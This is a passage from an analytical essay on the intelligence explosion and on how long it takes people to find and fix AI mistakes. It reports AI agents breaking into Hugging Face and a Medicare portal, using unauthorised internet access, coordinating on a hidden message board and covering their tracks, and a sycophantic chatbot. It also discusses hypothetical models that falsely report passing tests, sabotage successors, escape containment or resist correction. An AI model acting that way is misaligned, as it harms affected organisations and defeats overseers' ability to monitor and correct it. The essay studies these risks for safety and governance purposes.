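To measure capability, he uses the time horizons published by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needed people. After removing the share of progress due to more computing power, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The result depends on assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Research tasks also differ in ways that length doesn't capture, such as how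 much judgement they need.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1. He warns that this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, since the result depends on a simplified model and on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and can't describe fully automated research.

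The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 45% of it. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest estimate counts only gains that don't depend on scale. If it were right, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, far too low for an intelligence explosion.

| Work | Estimate | Needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Return of 1 to 4 in general; 0.5 to 2 with fixed computing power | Above 1 |
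| Cunningham and colleagues | Research effort rises by about 9% per index point | At least 15% |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency return of 1.07; capability return of 3.45 | Both above 1 |

These three estimates share some data, so they are not independent tests. Together, they make an explosion plausible but don't justify confidence that it will or won't happen.

### What the companies report

AI companies have the best evidence about their own research, but outsiders can rarely check it. Anthropic, for example, reported that 26% of its research was automated in August 2026. Tadepalli explains that the company divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Anthropic published only overall shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks Claude had taken over.

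Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and people spent all their time on the other 74%, the research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. That calculation leaves out work that people would never have attempted without AI, but it shows why automating a large share of the work need not speed up research much.

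Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from the companies:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

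All these figures are self-reported, and none directly measures how much faster AI is improving. An engineer can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures how much computing power the company uses for automated coding, not what that coding produces. A 100-fold increase suggests that OpenAI finds the coding systems valuable, but their use could have started from a tiny share of the company's computing power.

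Test results are mixed as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people at improving a program's performance, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models often fail at complex debugging, where they have to work out why something went wrong. These results fit the possibility that AI will speed up the measurable parts of research first.

People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But in a METR study of experienced programmers in early 2025, AI made them slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust such surveys.

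### A tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, assuming that AI research is fully automated at about today's running costs and that nothing else gets in the way. They are not forecasting that this will happen in the next year and a half.

A large speed-up doesn't require the loop to sustain itself. Full automation could suddenly add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and progress would jump even if it slowed afterwards. Forethought roughly guesses that AI software might then double in efficiency every month or two instead of every six months.

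Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the return to research is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all causes, including better hardware, but it would start from AI that could already do the work of AI researchers. If the return were 3, the later doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

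People who fear an intelligence explosion and people who doubt one can therefore both be partly right. The feedback loop in AI research might be too weak to sustain itself but still produce a year of progress that society couldn't handle.

### Whether better data would settle it

Better measurements would narrow the range of plausible answers. Companies could publish how much computing power they use to run experiments and automated researchers, and how quickly their software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that measure how much each improvement in a model adds to research.

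Such data might still not settle the question. Ord points out that a loop can strengthen for a while and then weaken, or start slowly and accelerate later, so measurements over a short period can't prove which will happen. The available measurements are also rough, which makes it hard to distinguish a return of 0.95 from one of 1.05, even though the two would lead to opposite outcomes.

Some popular measures could mislead people too. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

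People can also interpret the same results differently, as CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that held the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, pointed out in January 2026. Someone who expects the last research tasks to be the hardest could see Anthropic's 26% as the easy part of the work, while someone who expects steady automation could see the rise from 1% in five months as a sign that the rest will soon follow. CSET still wants companies to release more information, because existing evidence is patchy and mostly disclosed voluntarily. But the experts at its workshop disagreed partly because they had different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement, and it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance.

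## How long mistakes in current systems take to find and fix

People can measure how long they take to correct current AI systems, though nobody can time an intelligence explosion in advance. Several failures since 2025 have documented timelines, with some events recorded to the minute.

Correction has four stages:

- Noticing: someone realises that something is wrong.
- Understanding: people work out what happened, what caused it and whom it affected.
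- Repairing: they produce a fix, such as a corrected model, a new safeguard or a new rule.
- Putting the repair in force: the fix takes effect wherever the fault could do harm.

The last stage is separate because a repair can exist for years without helping anyone, as when a law has passed but its duties don't yet apply. The stages can also come in a different order. A company can withdraw a faulty product before it knows the cause, which ends the immediate harm but makes the mistake easier to repeat.

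The table gives the dates for five cases. A dash marks a stage without a firm date.

| Case | Mistake began | Noticed | Understood | Repaired | Repair in force | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 2 May, in outline | 27–28 April | 29 April | Some OpenAI testers had doubts before release; users complained after it |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July at Hugging Face; 19 July at OpenAI | Source on 20 July; causes by 26 August | By 16 July at Hugging Face | Only partly at OpenAI by 26 August | Hugging Face |
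| Medicare portal access | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 15 September | From 14 September | — | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | By 30 July | By 30 July | — | — | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Dutch childcare-benefits model | 2013 | 2017 by the Ombudsman; earlier by parents | 2020 | By 2020 | Compensation continued for years | Affected parents |

### A chatbot that flattered its users

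On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that users soon noticed it agreed with them even when it should have pushed back.

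By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode after five days.

OpenAI could act so quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had an older version ready. It also had many users who could notice the fault, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Few of them needed any expertise to recognise excessive praise. A subtler fault, such as slightly worse medical advice for one group of patients, could have lasted much longer.

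OpenAI could have caught even this fault sooner. Before the release, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably helped to cause the fault. It then judged the update partly by users' approval, which made the fault look like an improvement.

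OpenAI published this explanation on 2 May, calling it an early assessment. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when other measurements looked good. Restoring the old model had stopped the flattery, and these changes were meant to prevent a repeat. Neither step could help people who had already acted on bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas. The brief was prompted by a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

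### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and other credentials.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI software detected in routine security data. The company contained it without knowing whose model was responsible. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the weakness the agents first used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. It had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models and data it offers to the public.

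AI also made the intrusion quicker to understand. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so they blocked the requests. This briefly slowed the repair, and the company switched to a freely available model on its own computers.

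OpenAI took longer to realise what its agents were doing. Its staff found the agents after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

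The nine days between the start of the attack and the discovery of its source don't include a much longer delay beforehand. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that led staff to the same message board, but the employees on duty decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

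OpenAI made a partial repair before the attack, but it failed within days because the people making it had understood only part of the problem. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, the security team opened an investigation, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of this response didn't know about the board or grasp the importance of the agents' communication. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

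OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on much of its other work but chose not to apply it to these evaluations. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it with knowledge of the incident and with a monitoring system it had kept improving. Still, the software could evidently recognise much of the behaviour.

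The delay also harmed OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July, after the main attack on Hugging Face, the agents moved through OpenAI's research network. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The company also paused some training. By late August, some research was restarting under the new controls, while other work still needed better protection.

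There is less independent evidence about the missed warnings than about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the warnings missed in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself. Government investigators may add to it. In August, Alabama's attorney general ordered OpenAI to hand over information, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

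### Three months to confirm a breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the date as 19 June, since it was already early that day in Australia. The copied statistics were totals, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

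OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, nearly eight weeks later, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its records of earlier tests and training. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's warning.

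That warning took another month. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the message arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. Services Australia first looked at it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email.

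OpenAI had noticed the problem, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. While OpenAI gathered facts, the agency didn't know about the weakness, and someone with worse intentions could have found it. Telling the agency in August, even with incomplete information, would have removed the second-longest delay in the case.

OpenAI seems to have learned from the earlier delay. Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. When an agent got into another system in New South Wales, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Infobae identifies the system as a research database at the state's crime-statistics office. The faster report shows that much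 of the earlier delay was avoidable, but one case doesn't prove that the new process is reliable.

### Breaches at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest breach happened in April, at least three months before the public disclosure. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that harmful software released by one model had run on 15 systems.

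Anthropic made the disclosure after the Hugging Face attack, which had given every large developer a reason to look for similar cases. Meta also came forward after the attack, reporting that its own models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic later searched hundreds of millions of its own records for breaches of Australian government websites and told the parliamentary inquiry that it had found none. The search was broad, but an outsider would need access to those records to check it.

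### Seven years in the Netherlands

The false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against Dutch families took far longer to correct, and rapid technical progress had little to do with the delay. The Tax and Customs Administration began using its risk model in 2013. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that a parent without Dutch nationality could receive a higher risk score. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see the reasons for those scores.

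Parents knew something was wrong as soon as they received the demands for repayment. But they couldn't see the risk model and had trouble getting anyone to correct the decisions. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Dutch government, criticised the treatment of 232 families whose benefits the administration had stopped in 2014.

Some officials also knew of the problem. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, wrote that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned in January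 2021.

Removing nationality from a risk model is a small technical change, but it took years to persuade a government that thousands of parents were telling the truth. The parents had less power than the users who complained about ChatGPT's flattery, because OpenAI wanted to keep its customers, whereas the parents couldn't switch to another tax office.

The government promised each wronged family at least €30,000, but officials were still working through claims years later. By then some parents had lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages had ended.

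### The pace of law

A law that binds every company takes years, even though a company can change its own model overnight. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, so lawmakers added some during the negotiations, which ended in agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

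The Commission became able to enforce these duties more than five years after the proposal and about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Politicians took about two years and eight months to reach an agreement, and another two years and eight months passed before enforcement could begin. Developers used some of that time to prepare, and the Commission had to set up an office staffed to supervise them.

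Illinois will also wait a long time for a fix to take effect. The state's SB 315, a law on advanced AI, was signed in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028, about 17 months later at the earliest.

Australia reacted to the Medicare breach much faster, at least at first. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported the start of an official review on 24 September, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator that could impose large penalties, and said companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and security incidents.

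Under the recommendations, officials would consider a deadline for reports, but there is no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In September, a minister hoped to introduce AI safety bills before the end of the year. By November, Albanese planned to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government also kept the review's findings private. This limited what other agencies and companies could learn from the case.

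Lawmakers need time to gather evidence, hear objections and prepare, and a rushed law may itself need fixing. But until a law is in force, the public depends on what companies decide to do. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches by their agents, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

### Where the time went

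Developers usually stopped a faulty system quickly once they had found the problem. OpenAI replaced the flattering model within about two days of recognising the problem, and began shutting down the cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the agents in its network. People who prioritise the risks of present-day systems can reasonably take this as evidence that ordinary control still works, though it worked here because the models ran on computers their developers controlled.

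Most of the delay came before anyone with the power to act understood that they needed to. OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare breach for nearly eight of the 13 weeks between the intrusion and the confirmation of the weakness. In the Hugging Face and Dutch cases, someone inside the organisation had seen part of the problem long before the organisation acted. Better detection would help in cases like OpenAI's, but when someone has already noticed a problem, the organisation also has to pass the warning to the right person and accept that it may have to stop something valuable.

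The time it takes to find and fix mistakes matters for the argument that developers can practise on weaker systems before building dangerous ones. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and has since changed its methods. It had already had warnings from incidents in May and June, but those did less damage and led to less action. Such warnings are useful only if people recognise them, and it is easier to carry on as before when the harm is small.

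Fixing a mistake also doesn't undo its effects. Hugging Face could cancel a stolen password, but it couldn't make copied information secret again. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't undo people's conversations with a model by withdrawing it. Of these five cases, the Dutch families' case involved the least advanced technology and caused the most lasting harm.

### Mistakes that nobody has found

The average time to notice a mistake can't be estimated from these cases, because they include only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. Some AI failures from 2025 may still be undiscovered, and leaving them out would make detection look faster than it is.

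The search that uncovered the Medicare breach also found other incidents that had been missed. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, enough to fill roughly 50,000 one-terabyte laptops, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search went back to tests from November 2025. Some incidents could therefore have gone unnoticed for most of a year, and the search would not cover any earlier ones.

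The table is also biased in the other direction, because the best-known cases are unusually serious or embarrassing. Companies fix many small errors within hours, and nobody writes about them, so a typical mistake may take less time to correct than the ones in the table. For someone worried about a catastrophe, though, the serious cases are more informative than the typical ones.

Four of the five cases also come from two large AI companies that keep detailed records of what their models do. OpenAI could discover a June break-in in August because it still had a record of the agent's actions. Without such a record, it might be impossible to tell when a mistake like that happened. A small employer may keep no record of why its software rejected an applicant.

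## What faster change does to the correction of mistakes

AI keeps improving while people find and fix a mistake, so by the time the fix is ready, the systems in use may be more capable than the ones where the mistake began. At today's pace, the difference is tiny after a few days and noticeable after a few months. If progress became ten times faster, a delay of a few months could leave people trying to correct systems far more capable than any they had studied.

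### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, that people could lose control of machines simply by reacting too slowly. He argued that people might eventually understand any machine, but that this would be little use if they understood it only after it had done its work. He was answering the belief, held by many people at the time, that a machine must always remain under human control because humans had built it. Machines that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

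Wiener gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

Unlike the driver, who knows what is wrong but can't act in time, the factory owner could stop the machines with one order but doesn't know that he needs to. Wiener considered this lack of information just as disabling, and compared it to ataxia, in which a person with healthy muscles can't stand because they can't sense the position of their body. Much like the factory owner, OpenAI lacked the information it needed in the summer of 2026. It ran the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but didn't learn of the break-in for nearly eight weeks.

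Wiener concluded that if a machine's actions are too "fast and irrevocable" for people to step in, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

Wiener was mainly concerned with a machine that works faster than its owner can follow. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would also keep replacing the current one. He discussed a similar problem with machines that might learn to direct a war. He thought they couldn't learn from real wars, partly because military technology would change so much that by the time there was enough experience to learn from, it would be out of date. Lessons about AI could also go out of date if new systems arrived faster than people could study the old ones.

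### How much AI improves during a delay

A simple formula gives the growth in AI capability while people correct a mistake:

growth = 2^(L/D)

If correcting a mistake takes L days and capability doubles every D days, capability doubles L/D times before the correction takes effect.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have both estimated that AI time horizons now double about every four months. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's warning to the agency that ran the portal. At the estimated rate, time horizons would grow to about 1.6 times their earlier length in those 84 days, before the agency could start its repair.

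If progress were ten times faster, the doubling time would be 12.2 days. Over the same 84 days, capability would double 6.9 times, growing about 118-fold. Chan and colleagues calculate that at this pace, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

| Delay | Growth at today's pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days: release of the flattering GPT-4o update to its full withdrawal | 1.03 times | 1.3 times |
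| 9 days: start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI tracing it to its own agents | 1.05 times | 1.7 times |
| 84 days: Medicare break-in to OpenAI's warning | 1.6 times | 118 times |

The numbers in the last row are so far apart because growth compounds. If Wiener's factory made bottles ten times as fast, its owner would have ten times as many unsold bottles after six months. But when capability compounds, making progress ten times as fast raises the growth factor over the same period to the tenth power. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to send its warning in just over eight days to limit growth during the delay to a factor of 1.6.

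These figures assume that capability grows at a constant rate throughout the delay, and the right-hand column assumes a speed-up that may never happen, so they aren't forecasts. The growth matters only if the mistake affects newer systems or if newer systems can exploit it. Dutch families waited years for officials to correct false fraud accusations against them, but their losses didn't depend on how quickly the most advanced AI was improving.

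Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* for the wider problem of safety and governance measures falling behind rapidly changing capabilities. Writing after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from industry, universities, civil society and policymaking, they estimate that most of the safety practices they discuss take more than two years to prepare. Even at today's pace, two years contain about six doublings, enough for 63-fold growth, so preparations that begin only when a danger appears could come too late without any intelligence explosion.

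Governments may also be late to notice the danger. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British AI safety institutes tested models only before companies released them to outside users. They had no way to track the models that companies used internally for research, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

### What the figures measure

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index is measured in points added, not in multiples. Epoch AI recently estimated that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year. Over 84 days, that is a rise of about 3 points, or 32 at ten times the pace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, released in March 2023. At the faster pace, AI could therefore improve by more than the difference between those two models before OpenAI had sent its warning.

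If time horizons double three times in a year while the index rises 14 points, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. A 32-point rise in the index therefore describes the same progress as 118-fold growth in time horizons, though it sounds much less dramatic. As with chess ratings, steady progress can look linear or explosive depending on the scale.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Computing power available for AI has been doubling about every seven months, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight. Together, these trends double effective compute about every 3.7 months (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7). Over 84 days, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at that rate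 and about 170 at ten times the rate. But it measures the inputs to AI, which are only a rough guide to the results.

None of these quantities measures danger. An AI system with a time horizon 118 times as long isn't 118 times as dangerous. If its horizon started at one hour, it would reach 118 hours, or about three working weeks. METR's tests can't measure anything close to that because, as Ord points out, their longest tasks take a person about 16 hours.

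How dangerous a system is also depends on what it can access, what it aims to do and how well other people have protected their computers. Some dangerous abilities may matter mainly once a system crosses a threshold. For example, a system either can or can't keep itself running on outside computers after its developer tries to shut it down. A 5% improvement might cross that threshold, while a hundredfold improvement at routine programming might not. The growth figures show how far AI could move beyond the systems people have studied, but showing how much more harm the newer systems could do takes separate evidence.

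### Fewer systems to learn from

Doubling time doesn't show how large each step is. Ord compares a process that doubles capability in one second with another that quadruples it in two. They have the same doubling time, but the first gives people an intermediate system to study.

If capability doubles every D months and developers release a new generation every T months, each generation is 2^(T/D) times as capable as the last. With a release every three months and today's doubling time of four months, each generation is about 1.7 times as capable as the last. If progress were ten times as fast and releases stayed three months apart, each would be about 180 times as capable as the last, so one generation would bring as much progress as ten do today.

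As Chan and colleagues point out, the gap between generations could grow even if long training runs kept new ones from arriving more often.

Suppose AI agents start trying to escape their test environments when they are 10 times as capable as today's, and become impossible to contain at 100 times. These thresholds are invented to show why the size of each step in capability matters. At today's pace, with a new system every three months, the fifth new system would be the first to attempt an escape, and the ninth, a year later, would be the first that nobody could contain. If progress were ten times as fast and the release schedule stayed the same, the first new system would cross both thresholds. Developers would have had no warning from a weaker system, and the first escape attempt might succeed.

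Smaller steps help only if people have time to learn from them. If generation time also fell tenfold, to about nine days, each system would again be only 1.7 times as capable as the last, but the fifth and ninth systems would be about 36 days apart. A safety team that needed nine days to find and fix a problem might keep up, but one that needed 84 days would still be working on the fifth system when developers finished the ninth.

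Developers could also create intermediate systems on purpose. Chan and colleagues mention that companies can keep improving a model after its main training without starting from scratch. Researchers could stop and test it after each improvement, which would break one large step into several small ones. Christiano's hope that people can practise on weaker systems is more plausible if companies do this and leave enough time for the tests.

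### Flaws that pass to successors

If AI systems help build their successors, a mistake could spread to those successors before anyone repairs it. The calculations so far do not include this possibility.

Suppose a model has learned to claim that its code passed a test when it didn't, and developers train the next model on its work. The new model may learn the same habit and pass it to its own successor in the same way. If the developers discover the habit after 84 days, and new models arrive every three months, at most one successor is likely to have inherited it. If new models arrive every nine days, about nine could have. Developers would then have to work out where the habit began and which later models it affected.

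Clymer and colleagues describe how a system with harmful aims could deliberately pass on a flaw by putting dangerous knowledge or goals into training data, falsifying safety experiments, or inserting faults into code. Some companies also use one AI model to judge the behaviour of another during training, and a flawed judge could fail to report the same flaw in the new model. People would then take longer to notice the original mistake. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt every later AI system.

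Companies usually fix a faulty model by returning to an older version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and lost little because the previous version was only days old. At ten times today's pace, an 84-day-old version could be less than a hundredth as capable as the current one, at least as measured by time horizons. A company would be reluctant to give up so much progress, and might try to patch the newest system instead, without knowing how many other faults that system had inherited. Lermen fears a worse case, in which a strongly superhuman system resists any attempt to correct or replace it. The company might then be unable to go back, retrain or pause even if it wanted to.

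Flaws don't always pass from one system to the next. Developers combine training material from many sources, test new models and sometimes train a bad habit out of them. A system could deliberately corrupt its successor only if it had harmful aims and could hide what it was doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their tracks but didn't try to shape a successor. Clymer and colleagues describe such sabotage as a threat to prepare for, not something they have observed.

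### People understand less and take longer

Correction could also slow down as people do less of the research and lose the skill to spot mistakes. Lermen warns that automated researchers could produce far more work than people could read.

Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading for 40 hours a week would average about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million to one within four years if computing power keeps growing at its current rate and the number of agents grows with it.

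The estimate assumes that the agents are nearly always busy. Supervisors also don't need to read everything, just as the head of a laboratory doesn't read every line of code that staff write but can question the person who wrote it. If one AI system wrote the code and another summarised it, the supervisor has to trust the summary or spend time checking the code.

People also tend to check an automated system less after it has worked well for a while. Lermen cites evidence of this complacency from automation other than AI, and expects it to be worse in AI research because the work is hard to check. After good early results, a later mistake could therefore be less likely to be noticed.

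This would lengthen the delay in the formula just as the doubling time was getting shorter. If the 84-day delay doubled to 168 days, capability would grow about 2.6-fold during the delay at today's pace and about 14,000-fold at ten times that pace. The larger figure is probably unrealistic because growth might reach some limit first, but losing human understanding would still do far more damage during rapid progress.

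### A short lead over rivals becomes a large one

The same formula applies to competition between companies or countries if L is the number of days a rival is behind. Suppose two companies follow the same path, but one begins three months later. At today's pace, the leader's systems are about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. At ten times the pace, the same three-month gap makes them about 180 times as capable, even if the follower does nothing wrong.

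*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps accelerating, the relative gap between a leader and those behind it widens, even when all of them follow the same path. A country or company with a temporary lead could also try to make it permanent, for example by acquiring scarce minerals or good sites for power generation before others understood their value.

Rivals help keep a powerful company or government in check. If one becomes too strong for anyone else to resist, others may have to wait for it to correct its own mistakes.

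Technology also spreads, which could help prevent this. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that AI models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. At today's pace, four months is one doubling, so the downloadable models are about half as capable. At ten times the pace, four months would contain ten doublings, and the best private models would be about 1,000 times as capable as the downloadable ones.

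The lag might not stay at four months, though. If faster research also helped followers copy new ideas ten times faster, they would be only about 12 days behind, and the relative gap would stay the same. A short lead becomes a large one only if followers speed up less than the leader or start speeding up later. Secrecy makes both more likely, because companies first use their newest systems internally.

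### When speed does not matter

Rapid progress doesn't always make a mistake worse. The argument fails under any of four conditions.

**The mistake is harmless at every level of capability.** If a model uses too many exclamation marks, a much stronger model with the same habit is only annoying. But people may misjudge which mistakes are harmless. Excessive flattery might seem minor in a weak chatbot but could become serious in a system that was very good at persuading people.

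**Growth soon reaches a ceiling.** Ord lists several possible limits, including a lack of training data, the physical limits of computer chips and the limits of current algorithms. Progress could stop well below the best intelligence that is theoretically possible. He models this with the equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is capability, k sets the pace and K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while A is small compared with K, then slows to nothing as A approaches it. Suppose the ceiling is five times today's capability. After 84 days, capability would have grown about 1.4 times at today's pace and about 4.8 times at ten times the pace, instead of 118. But this helps only if the ceiling is below the level at which the mistake becomes catastrophic, and nobody knows where it is.

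If people can stop a faulty system within a day of the fault appearing, capability grows by only about 6% in that time, even at ten times today's pace. They can then take months to understand the fault, as long as they also stop building new systems on top of that system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to a car manufacturer recalling a faulty model. A recall fails if the system has already copied itself elsewhere, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a stolen or escaped system might keep improving itself for months or years.

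**Correction speeds up by the same amount.** If progress and correction both become ten times faster, a repair that took 84 days takes 8.4, and capability still grows about 1.6 times before it is made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if everything in the past century had sped up equally, the same events would have happened in the same order. But technology could speed up much more than people. Ten times more technological change per day would then be like change at the normal rate if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

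The Cuban missile crisis shows how faster change could affect decisions. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Nobody can check his opinion, but it suggests that people who hurry to correct a mistake may choose a worse correction.

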